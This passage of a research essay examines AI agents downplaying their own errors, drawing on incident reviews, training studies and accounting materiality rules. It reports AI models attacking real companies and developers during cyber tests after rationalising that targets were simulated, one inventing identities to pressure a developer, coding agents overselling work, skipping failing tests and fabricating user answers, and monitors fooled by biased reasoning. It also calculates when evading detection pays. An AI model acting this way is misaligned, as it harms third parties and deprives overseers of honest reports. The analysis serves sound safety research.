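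Hypothetical questions were much less useful. When asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real, the research model answered no 225 times out of 300. It continued the task anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. An agent's promise to report serious errors probably deserves about as little weight, since the agent can technically keep it by never classifying an error as serious.

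The model also followed recent instructions more reliably than older ones. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the scope of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, but 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to keep going also contributed to the model's biased reading of evidence. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, and over a job of that length an agent could easily stop applying severity definitions that it read at the start. Repeating the definitions whenever the agent has to rate an error would take almost no effort.

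Opus 4.7 responded to facts more readily than Mythos 5 did. In replays of the moments around the attack, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user's message explicitly prohibited it. This looks more like an uncorrected bad assumption than a judgement that resists correction. But the model raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays, and an agent that never checks a convenient assumption can underrate many errors.

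None of these models was working under a disclosure rule, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents. The models' misjudgements let them continue the task, not avoid a report. The transcripts are good evidence that a model can misread the facts that determine severity, in a way that suits what it is doing, but they do not show that a reporting threshold would lead to similar misreadings.

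The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Language models did much of the scoring, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single rates, so the rise from 13% to 27% is more reliable than the 56% figure. All of the Mythos 5 answers also come from repeated sampling of a single run.

Newer models did better when Anthropic inserted them into the same transcripts. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted that the reasoning was biased at or near 100% of the time, whereas Mythos 5 did so in about 23% of answers about its own transcript. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models because they were judging another model's conduct. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, that change removed most of the leniency. Anthropic warns that the answers may not carry over to a model's own actions.

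### How Anthropic's own reading changed

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), was milder. It appeared on July 30, a week after the company began reviewing its transcripts. It stated as fact that Claude had believed the package registry was part of the simulation, and it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim about Claude's belief the same day.

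The July account reported that Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and had then talked itself out of that thought. It also criticized how far the model had gone. But it accepted the model's own explanation for continuing, which made the incident look like an honest mistake.

Six weeks later, after the experiments, Anthropic attributed the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness, and judged it more severe than anything of the kind it had reported before. The facts about the Mythos 5 run had barely changed. The main difference was that Anthropic no longer accepted the model's account of what it had believed. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor still accepted that account.

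The second review also weakened the most reassuring finding of the first. In July, Anthropic had noted that its most recent model stopped once it recognized a real company, and had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

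People who rate an incident afterward can therefore adopt the agent's downgraded rating, even when they have the full record and time to read it. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR. It initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

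Two other METR publications on Anthropic are easy to mistake for the results of that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. A November 5 METR report covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from the work on the hacking incidents. Neither publication should count as independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings.

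Some outside evidence on Mythos 5 comes from a July 2026 exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model as finding it more likely that the software-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The model then apparently concluded that the developers it encountered there were part of the exercise.

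AISI's experiments cast doubt on the idea that stating the facts clearly enough will always stop a model from going ahead with a harmful plan. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model carried on even after AISI had repeatedly told it that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. When AISI asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and went ahead. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, one unambiguous line had been enough to stop the original plan, but the two experiments involved different situations. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, AISI's technical paper says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

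Mythos 5 also acted more deceptively in this case, inventing identities to pressure a developer. Anthropic's finding that the models did not try to conceal evidence covers only the four incidents in its own assessment.

### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

All of these transcripts come from exercises that instructed a model to attack something, but most agents do more routine work. One study examined 8,600 recorded coding sessions, drawn from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. A language model read each session and looked for overselling, which means telling the user that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the public sessions.

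The 1.8% includes both agents that claimed to have run tests they never ran and agents that left a known error out of their summary. The published figure does not separate them, so it is not a rate of downgrading. The researchers also found that omissions were harder to catch than false statements. They counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone showed serious consequences or blatant misconduct. This helps explain why the figure is so far below the 37.24% found by Yang and colleagues, who counted unsupported claims of any size.

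The same study found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their work in 1.9% of the public sessions, and some of these more closely resemble an agent rating the severity of its own mistake. Agents often justified skipping a failing test by saying that the failure had existed before they started or concerned unrelated files. Either claim, if true, would make the failure minor from the user's point of view. The agents seldom checked these claims, and the researchers often couldn't because they had the transcript but not the full code, so most of these cases remain ambiguous. An auditor with access to the code could settle many of them by running the test on the code as it was before the agent changed it.

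### PocketOS and the value of a confession

Agents do not always play down their errors. In the Live Science story mentioned earlier, an agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS in April 2026. According to the founder, when he confronted the agent, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given.

Even if the account is accurate, we can learn little from the reply about how the agent rates its errors. The founder already knew about the loss, so a harsh verdict gave him no new information, and his question made clear that something had gone badly wrong. One session in the study of 8,600 coding sessions was similar. An agent's tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies, and each time the agent recorded a specific decision by the user. The agent admitted that it had made up all the answers, and that the file recording them was invalid,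 only after the puzzled user asked where they had come from.

Opus 4.7 also described its errors frankly when questioned, after claiming in most of its earlier answers that it was authorized. An agent can confess like this even if it rated the same errors "minor" an hour earlier. To judge whether an agent rates its errors accurately, an operator needs the ratings the agent wrote before anyone pointed the errors out.

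## How training could teach an agent to downgrade, and what reduces it

Suppose a company trains its database agent by reinforcement learning, and a grader scores each finished job from 0 to 1. If the agent makes a serious error and reports it as serious, the grader lowers the score to 0.60. If the agent reports the same error as minor, the grader treats the job as nearly clean and gives it 0.95. If a check exposes the downgrade, the job scores 0.

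Let *p* be the chance that a check catches a downgrade. The average score for downgrading is then

**0.95 × (1 − *p*)**

When *p*, the chance that a downgrade is caught, is 5%, downgrading earns an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for an honest report. Downgrading earns more until *p* reaches about 37%. To reach that rate, a company needs to check far more than 37% of the log entries, because a checker can read an entry and miss the problem. If checkers read half of the entries and recognize 60% of the downgrades in them, *p* is 30%, and downgrading still earns more than an honest report.

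The company can choose how many entries to check, and it can also change the scores. If an honest report scored 0.80, downgrading would no longer score higher on average than honest reporting once the company checked 16% of entries. If instead a caught downgrade scored −1 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be 18%.

These scores are invented, and the argument depends on the grader learning of the error mainly from the agent. If an automatic test counts the missing customer records, the job loses the same points however the agent rates the error. The incentive to downgrade an error is therefore strongest when the error is hard to discover independently, which is also when the user most needs an honest report.

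### How a higher score becomes a habit

During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at the same task, and the attempts differ by chance. Suppose 16 attempts all delete the 340 customer records. The agent reports a serious error in 12 of them and a minor one in the other 4. If nobody catches the 4 understated reports, the average score across all 16 attempts is 0.69.

GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. The four downgrades score 0.26 above the average and the twelve honest reports 0.09 below it. The training step makes the text of the above-average attempts slightly more likely and the text of the others slightly less likely. In the next round, perhaps five attempts in 16 call the error minor, and they again score above average. When a check catches a downgrade, training makes its text less likely, but with a 5% chance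 of detection this happens too rarely to reverse the trend.

None of these steps requires the agent to intend to hide anything. The method also reinforces the words that led up to the rating. If the four attempts justified "minor" with the sentence "the affected entries were mostly test data", that sentence becomes more likely too, even when it is false. After enough rounds, the agent may reason its way to a low rating without thinking about the user, the threshold or the score.

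The threshold concentrates the incentive at one point on the scale:

| Agent's rating | Message to user | Score if nobody catches a downgrade | Gain from rating one class lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Serious | Yes | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Minor | No | 0.95 | 0 |
| Trivial | No | 0.95 | – |

Downgrading an error can raise the agent's score only if it moves the rating across the threshold, so calling a critical error serious gains nothing, and neither does calling a minor error trivial. The gain also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose checkers catch 5% of downgrades when the error was barely serious but 50% when the agent wiped a whole database. Downgrading the wiped database then scores 0.48 on average, which is less than an honest report would score. Training on these scores would produce an agent that reports disasters faithfully and downgrades borderline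 cases. An operator who tested it only on disasters would find nothing wrong, so a test needs many errors just above the threshold.

A low rating is not by itself evidence that training rewarded low ratings, since self-attribution bias can lower them without any such reward.

### When the reward ignores the report

Many training recipes score only whether the task succeeded. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects whether models admit failure. The main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. The researchers taught a small model to admit failed attempts, then trained it with rewards for correct solutions only. They ran this second stage 20 times. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

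The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before the reinforcement learning to 63% after it, and ten models ended above the starting point and ten below. The reward did not consistently push models towards silence, and very small random differences in training determined which way each model's rate moved. In the most extreme of eight tests, the researchers continued one half-finished run ten times, changing only the random sampling, and the admission rates ended between 11% and 88%.

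Training did systematically discourage admissions of failure in one way. GRPO applies the reward or penalty for an attempt's score to every word in the attempt. Models admit failure in attempts that failed, so the admission is penalized along with the wrong answer. This happened in all 517 groups with the relevant mix of attempts. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from that penalty in a pilot with three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding made the runs more consistent, so the penalty explains little of the variation between runs. The same kind of penalty could still affect severity ratings. An agent writes "serious" mostly in jobs that went badly, so training could make the word rarer even if the grader never reads the rating.

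Two results from the same study suggest ways to keep reporting stable. The researchers trained models to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, and the phrase's frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Clear training examples of what counts as serious might stabilize ratings in the same way. The researchers also penalized the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, which made admission rates much more uniform. The penalty somewhat reduced the small models' puzzle-solving ability. It also preserves whatever reporting habits the model started with, so it helps only if those were good.

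The study used mostly small models solving puzzles, and admitting a failure is simpler than rating how serious it is. Still, it shows that two versions of an agent can do equally well on a task but report their errors very differently. For an operator, this means the results of a rating test on one version may not hold for the next.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) found that when groups of agents were trained on collective rewards, their reporting to humans declined persistently in two of three oversight scenarios, though they mostly still recognized what was wrong. In a whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell and later recovered. One hypothesis in the paper is that training never rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside their own setting.

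### How models learn the justifications

An agent that downgrades its errors usually gives reasons, and training can teach it to do so even when only its answer is rewarded. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The other four each rewarded a fixed preference for safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. For ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured the best-scoring answer over the worst. Howe and Carroll then gave the model written principles opposite to the behaviour that training had rewarded, and had it reason through them before answering.

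Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly twisted them to fit what they did. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 of the same examples, matching Gemini's score exactly in 27 and coming within a point in 46. In one example, a model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

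The reward put no direct pressure on the reasoning. Models trained to prefer safe options found reasons for caution even when the principles called for risk, and models trained to prefer risky options did the reverse. An agent that has learned to rate its mistakes "minor" might also find reasons for that rating, regardless of the definitions it is given.

Howe and Carroll also had an untrained copy of the small model check the answers. As training went on, this monitor more often approved answers after reading the reasoning, even though it correctly rejected the same answers when shown them alone. The larger Gemini model was misled by at most two of about 60 examples, so a capable reader can see through most arguments of this kind.

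The setup made justification easy because, in the four preference settings, the prompt asked the model which answer it believed was right before taking it through the principles. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning still increased over training in most settings, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars. They also doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that contradicts the company's own rules.

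In the experiments above, the model was given the principles only after training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, started by teaching five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using what they call character training. The rules included being honest, never gaming an evaluation and never helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as maths problems.

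The rules slowed the learning but did not stop it. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, and the models with character training did so for 60%. By 120 steps the rates were about equal. The models with character training prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply. The original model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

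This study is especially relevant because its rule sets a severity threshold by forbidding help with *serious* harm. In many of their arguments, the models played down the severity. One model reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". When asked how to use stolen card details without getting caught, another noted that this was "non-lethal crime", and a third that the request involved no violence. These models still treated serious harm as forbidden but classed the request as less serious. This is the closest published parallel to learned downgrading, although the models were rating a user's request, not their own errors.

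The study also suggests that good written definitions may not be enough. The models had learned their rules well before the opposing training began, yet reminding them of the rules afterwards left their refusals far below the earlier level. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference. But Khursheed and colleagues note that the arguments remained visible in the chain of thought, so a monitor could look for a model that repeatedly argues its way around its rules. They studied only one fairly small model, and they call the reward for harmful answers very contrived.

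### Do graders prefer reassuring reports?

The calculation at the start gave 0.95 to a job with a reassuring report and 0.60 to the same job with a worrying one. There is evidence that model graders can make this sort of mistake. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the reasoning in records of agents' work without changing any of the actions, and graders became substantially more likely to judge the task a success. In one example, an agent booked the wrong check-in date, and the grader accepted it after the researchers altered the reasoning to say the date was right.

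The Anthropic monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its break-in made a similar mistake. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Graders in real training runs may reward low severity ratings, but this is conjecture. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have read files they never opened, and they cite a suggestion that agents learn to optimize for apparent success. But they tested finished models, so their results cannot show how the behavior arose.

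Example reports could have the same effect before any reinforcement learning begins. Developers often show a model sample outputs to imitate. If most of the sample reports end calmly, with one or two small caveats, the model may learn to end its own reports the same way. That is plausible, but none of the studies described here has counted the severity ratings in such examples.

A company can test its own grader without training anything. It can take a finished job that contains a serious error, write two reports that differ only in the severity rating, and compare their scores. If the report that rates the error "minor" scores higher, the grader rewards downgrading.

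### What Anthropic found in its own training

After the break-ins, Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning runs for biased reasoning. A model classifier flagged episodes in which Claude recognized a constraint, reasoned toward a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table shows the share of all training episodes that the classifier flagged.

| Model | Early in training | Middle | Late |
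|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

For Mythos 5, Anthropic also sorted the flagged episodes by type. "Explaining away failures" made up 10.5% of them. In the published example, the model cannot work out why a test fails and dismisses the failure as an unrelated glitch. The largest group, at 42.1%, was "the tests won't check this". Here the model admits that an action technically breaks the rules but notes that the grading covers only the final state of the files, and that the rule exists only to prevent mishaps. The model is considering what the grader will see and also treating the breach as minor.

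If training rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should become more common as training goes on. It did not, and in two models it became less common. Anthropic concludes that its training does not obviously reward biased reasoning in a consistent way, although it found no root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5. In simulated test scenarios, Opus 5's average bias score also fell, from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 late in training, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased.

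This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models rationalize more. It is much weaker evidence about the incentive in the calculation, because nothing suggests that Anthropic's training tasks included a disclosure threshold. Without one, the score does not jump between "serious" and "minor", and the calculation predicts no increase in rationalizing.

The overall rate could also stay near 2.5% if training removed rationalizations that earn no reward while strengthening those that do. Anthropic's overall rates don't show whether attempts with biased reasoning scored higher than attempts at the same task without it. Comparing the scores of many attempts at each task would be more informative.

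The classifier probably also misses some downgrading, because it looks for a model that notices a constraint and argues past it, and an agent that simply writes "minor" and moves on makes no such argument. The percentages are shares of all episodes, most of which may contain no failure to explain away. Multiplying 10.5% by the late-training rate of 2.0% gives about 0.2% of Mythos 5's episodes. If one episode in fifty involved a failure worth reporting, the model would have explained away about a tenth of those failures.

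Anthropic's findings also suggest that an agent could learn to give low ratings without being rewarded for concealment. Many of the company's training tasks take place in simulations, and it suspects that its models have become too ready to assume they are in one. Deleting 340 customer records from a simulated database harms nobody, so "minor" is arguably the correct rating. An agent that learned to rate errors in simulations could carry the habit over to a live system, where the same rating would be badly wrong. This extension to severity ratings is speculative, but it would be consistent with flat rates, since the ratings would have been accurate throughout training.

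### Rewarding an agent for accepting failure

Anthropic builds some training tasks to teach restraint. It makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then rewards the model only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. The model therefore scores highest by admitting that the work is unfinished.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and included early tasks of this kind in only one of them. It had weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. The company now considers that choice a mistake and no longer believes the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

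In a later comparison, a half-trained version of the model had an average bias score of 5.2. Further training lowered the score to 4.1 in the released model and to about 2.8 in a variant trained on more of these tasks, a drop about twice as large.

The tasks may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic says the released version also had new penalties for unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that avoids asking questions may be more inclined to settle a doubt in its own favour. Each average comes from 60 simulated runs scored by another model. The tasks reward stopping rather than accurate reporting, so an agent could rightly give up on an impossible job and still log the damage it did while trying as minor.

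### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions directly. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, whether it met each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the verdicts are and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the score for the main answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a breach, which removes the 0.35 penalty for an admission in the earlier calculation.

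In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, not just of those with a breach. If the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess nearly 9% of its breaches.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. The model's main answers got worse over training because it learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. But its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them, and it eventually confessed nearly every breach. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to write than a consistent invented one.

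According to OpenAI's description, the confession grader checks whether the model admitted each breach, and severity is not among its criteria. An agent could confess, "I deleted rows that were not duplicates; minor", and get full marks for accurately admitting the breach. It might lose marks if it never checked whether the rows were test data, because confessions must also report uncertainties. The 4.4% is therefore not a missed-disclosure rate.

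OpenAI also reports that nearly all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about lying but less so about biased judgement, since a model whose biased reasoning led it to conclude that it had made no serious mistake would also fail to realize it had made one. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little training data.

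### Training on admitted mistakes

A method that needs fewer resources is to train the model on examples of truthful self-reports. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns with a second objective, which they told it to keep confidential.

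When asked afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. The fine-tuned model's F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. This score combines the share of secret objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The model confessed to a nonexistent objective in at most 1% of cases.

The admissions were least reliable when the question was about harm. The fine-tuned model readily agreed that it had hidden goals, but was less likely to choose the statement that its behaviour could cause harm. Some of the secret objectives, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. Li, Phuong and Tan also suspect that earlier training has made models avoid describing themselves with words like "harmful". An agent with that tendency might say exactly which records it deleted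 and still avoid the word "serious".

A further experiment used hard questions that the model confidently got wrong. Most of the gain in honesty disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call those answers false, which they were. Much of it returned when they trained the model to call them true, as it believed. The method apparently teaches a model to report what it believes, so it should help against an agent that knows an error is serious and writes "minor", but it may do little for an agent whose judgement is already biased.

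The training also made the model less obedient to operators. When a user's instruction conflicted with the operator's, the fine-tuned model followed the operator 61% of the time, compared with 72% before. Since the operator had ordered the model to keep its objective secret, some of the new honesty may come from this weaker obedience, though the researchers doubt that it is the main cause. Weaker obedience would be a problem for a disclosure rule, because the operator usually writes that rule.

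Anthropic compared methods for making models more honest in several settings, some of which led models to lie, and variants of honesty fine-tuning performed best. OpenAI's alignment blog describes training agents to call a tool to report their own misbehaviour while they work. The training used about 400 pairs of runs per model, in which the agents misbehaved on instruction, and the trained agents also reported misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. But a call to such a tool only shows that something is wrong, not how serious it is. The models that Golchin and Wetter tested could also report themselves through a tool, and when they did, they labelled almost everything "low".

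It is uncertain whether what models learn in short conversations carries over to long agent jobs. It did in *Spilling the Beans*, but not in the study by Khursheed and colleagues. In that study, one part of the training rewarded cheating on coding tasks, while about a quarter of the training rewarded good answers to questions about the rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. The models learned to cheat as much as they did without those questions. An important difference is that nothing in the training for *Spilling the Beans* rewarded the opposite of what it was meant to teach. Honesty training may generalize well until another part of the training rewards dishonesty. If so, a company should correct a grader that favours reassuring reports before adding examples of honest ones.

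### Scoring accuracy in both directions

If training tries to reduce downgrading by scoring "serious" above "minor" regardless of the facts, the agent learns to overrate its mistakes instead. It calls mistyped paths serious and sends so many messages that the user stops reading them.

The reward should instead depend on the distance between the agent's rating *r* and a reference rating *s*. With four classes, a simple version is

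**rating score = 1 − |*r* − *s*| / 3**

The deleted customer records have a reference rating of 3, so the agent scores 1 for calling that mistake "serious", 0.67 for "minor" or "critical", and 0.33 for "trivial". A mistyped path has a reference rating of 1, so the agent scores 1 for "trivial" and 0.33 for "serious". The agent can no longer raise its score by moving every rating up or down.

Operators may reasonably consider a missed serious error worse than a needless message. Suppose an agent loses three points for the first and one for the second. If it thinks an error is serious with probability *P*, it loses an average of 3*P* points by staying silent and 1 − *P* by disclosing, so disclosing is better whenever *P* is above 25%. The heavier penalty therefore leads the agent to rate many doubtful errors as serious, which is mild inflation. An operator can get the same caution by keeping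 the penalties equal and telling the agent to disclose doubtful cases too, so that "serious" still means the agent thinks the error is more likely serious than not.

Agents could still exploit a score that covers only individual log entries, by leaving errors out of the log or splitting one error into several smaller ones. The trainer should therefore treat an unlogged error as if the agent had rated it zero, and score the 340 deletions as one event, not as 17 batches.

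The score for the agent's rating should also stay separate from the score for the job, as in OpenAI's confessions. The simplest way to do this is to have the job's grader examine the work without seeing the agent's report. Downgrading an error then cannot raise the job's score, even if the grader missed the error.

Reference ratings are expensive, but a trainer can instead plant errors of known severity or use tasks in which a test measures the damage exactly. However, *Spilling the Beans* found that admissions generalized far less when the model was trained to admit wrong answers that someone else had put in its conversation than when it was trained to admit ones it had learned to give itself. Tasks that lead an agent to make its own errors are therefore probably better for training than planted errors. None of these studies trained an agent on severity ratings, so it is unknown whether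 learning to rate staged errors accurately would lead an agent to rate real ones accurately.

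## How people inflate and deflate the severity of incidents

People also classify incidents when they have a stake in the result, such as pay, reputation or a performance target. Accounting researchers have measured how classifications differ when their consequences differ. Nobody appears to have done this for an agent rating its own errors. The table compares four settings.

| Setting | Classes, from low to high | What a higher class triggers | Who gains from a lower class | Who gains from a higher class |
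|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (US) | Adjustment, revision, full restatement | A public warning not to rely on past accounts | Managers whose pay or reputation is at risk | Rarely anyone in the company |
| Police records (US) | Simple assault, aggravated assault | The case counts as violent crime in national figures | Commanders judged on those figures | A unit asking for more officers |
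| Hospitals (England) | No harm, low, moderate, severe, death | From "moderate" up, a legal duty to tell the patient and apologize | Staff who fear a complaint | Staff who want a hazard fixed |
| Software outages | Often SEV4 up to SEV1 | An urgent response and usually a written review | A team with a reliability target | A team that needs help quickly |

### What makes an accounting error material

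When a company finds an error in its published accounts, its managers decide whether the error is material, and the auditor has to accept their judgement. An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Many companies and auditors treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as senior managers taking company money for themselves. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), written by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies in the United States, describes a hypothetical company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. The managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because none of them exceeds 5%. The SEC staff accept the 5% threshold as a first step but say that companies and auditors may not rely on it alone.

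One reason is that the importance of an error depends on its circumstances. A 4% overstatement could hide that the company missed analysts' forecasts, or earn its managers a bonus. The bulletin lists nine such considerations, including whether the error affects compliance with regulations or a loan agreement, and whether it conceals an unlawful transaction.

Another reason is that a fixed cut-off shows managers how much they can misstate. The SEC staff thought investors would care about a practice of misstating profits by amounts just below a threshold, even if each misstatement was small. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) says the SEC issued the bulletin because it feared that managers were using rules of thumb to hide small errors that could still matter to investors.

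The same objections apply to an agent. The 340 deleted customer records are 0.7% of a database of 50,000, so the deletion would count as minor under a rule that defined "serious" as a loss of more than 5%. The agent could also easily defend that rating, since the percentage would be correct.

The bulletin also covers a company that splits its errors into small pieces. Managers must consider each error separately and then all of them together, because ten small errors can add up to a material one. But they may not use one error to cancel another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of costs leaves the profit correct. An agent that logs its deletions in 17 batches should likewise have to rate them as a whole, and restoring another customer's records would not make the deletions less serious.

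### Full restatements and quieter revisions

If an error is material to past accounts, the company must restate them. It also files a non-reliance 8-K, a public notice that warns investors not to rely on the old figures. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

A revision, or "little r" restatement, is for an error that was immaterial in each past year but would distort the current year if the company corrected it all at once. Say a company earns $100 million a year and overstates its profit by $3 million in each of four years. It might judge the 3% error immaterial each year. But subtracting the whole $12 million from this year's profit would reduce it by 12%, so the company corrects the earlier years' figures in its next report instead. The correction appears in a footnote, and the company does not have to file the public warning.

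If the error is immaterial to both the past and the current accounts, the company can record the correction in the current year. This is called an out-of-period adjustment, and it attracts the least attention of any type of correction.

Sara Lee, a food company, corrected $12 million of errors from 2008 and told investors in its annual report that management believed the errors were immaterial. The SEC asked for the analysis behind that belief, and Sara Lee sent 13 pages showing that the effect on profit exceeded 5% in several periods. Acito and colleagues report that the correspondence ended there, so the SEC was apparently satisfied. Sara Lee may well have been right, but investors could not have checked its judgement from the annual report, because the company disclosed the percentages only when the SEC asked for its analysis.

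### Whether managers choose the quieter class to protect themselves

In *Assessing Materiality*, a statement from the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, Munter (2022) warned that some companies' analyses seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial. He said companies might be tempted to do this to avoid consequences such as damage to their reputation, a lower share price and the loss of executives' bonuses.

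Munter also said that some companies claimed investors don't use the part of the accounts that was wrong, or that other companies had made the same mistake. Others argued that a second error offset the first. An agent could easily make similar arguments, such as "nobody queries that table" or "the old script did this too".

In 1999, the SEC staff wrote that circumstances can make a small error material. Companies also argued the reverse, that circumstances could make a large error immaterial. Munter didn't rule this out, but he thought it became harder to defend as the error grew. An operator who lists considerations beside a numerical limit should therefore state whether they can lower a severity rating or only raise it.

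Munter reported that revisions rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. This is only weak evidence of bias, because better internal controls could also have left companies with fewer large errors to correct. The trend has since reversed. In the Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, which covers 5,793 restatements, full restatements fell from 28% to 18% of the total over the seven years from 2013, then rose to 38% in 2022.

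A single type of company can change the ratio of full restatements to revisions. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on the voluntary adoption of compensation recovery provisions* (2022) counts 911 full restatements and 559 revisions in 2021. Without special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money on the stock market to buy another business, the figures are 81 and 257. Similarly, an operator who sees an agent's share of "minor" ratings rise should not assume that the agent is underrating its mistakes, because it may be making smaller ones.

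Better evidence comes from comparing managers who had different amounts to lose. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, checked revisions against the SEC's guidance and common benchmarks, and found that 29% met at least one criterion for materiality. She calls these revisions suspect. They were 15% to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback policy, which required executives to repay bonuses after a full restatement.

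The pattern was especially clear when the policy applied even to executives who had done nothing wrong, and when the correction significantly reduced past profits. Managers had more to lose in both situations, which makes chance or ordinary confusion a less likely explanation. However, companies chose their own clawback policies at the time and may have differed in other ways. A revision that meets one criterion is also not necessarily misclassified, since managers are supposed to weigh all the circumstances.

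The size of the effect is uncertain. *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?*, Thompson's 2019 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an earlier version of the study in which 45% of revisions met a criterion. In that version, companies with clawbacks reported 70.1% of their material misstatements as revisions, compared with 26.8% for companies without them. The published estimates are much smaller but in the same direction.

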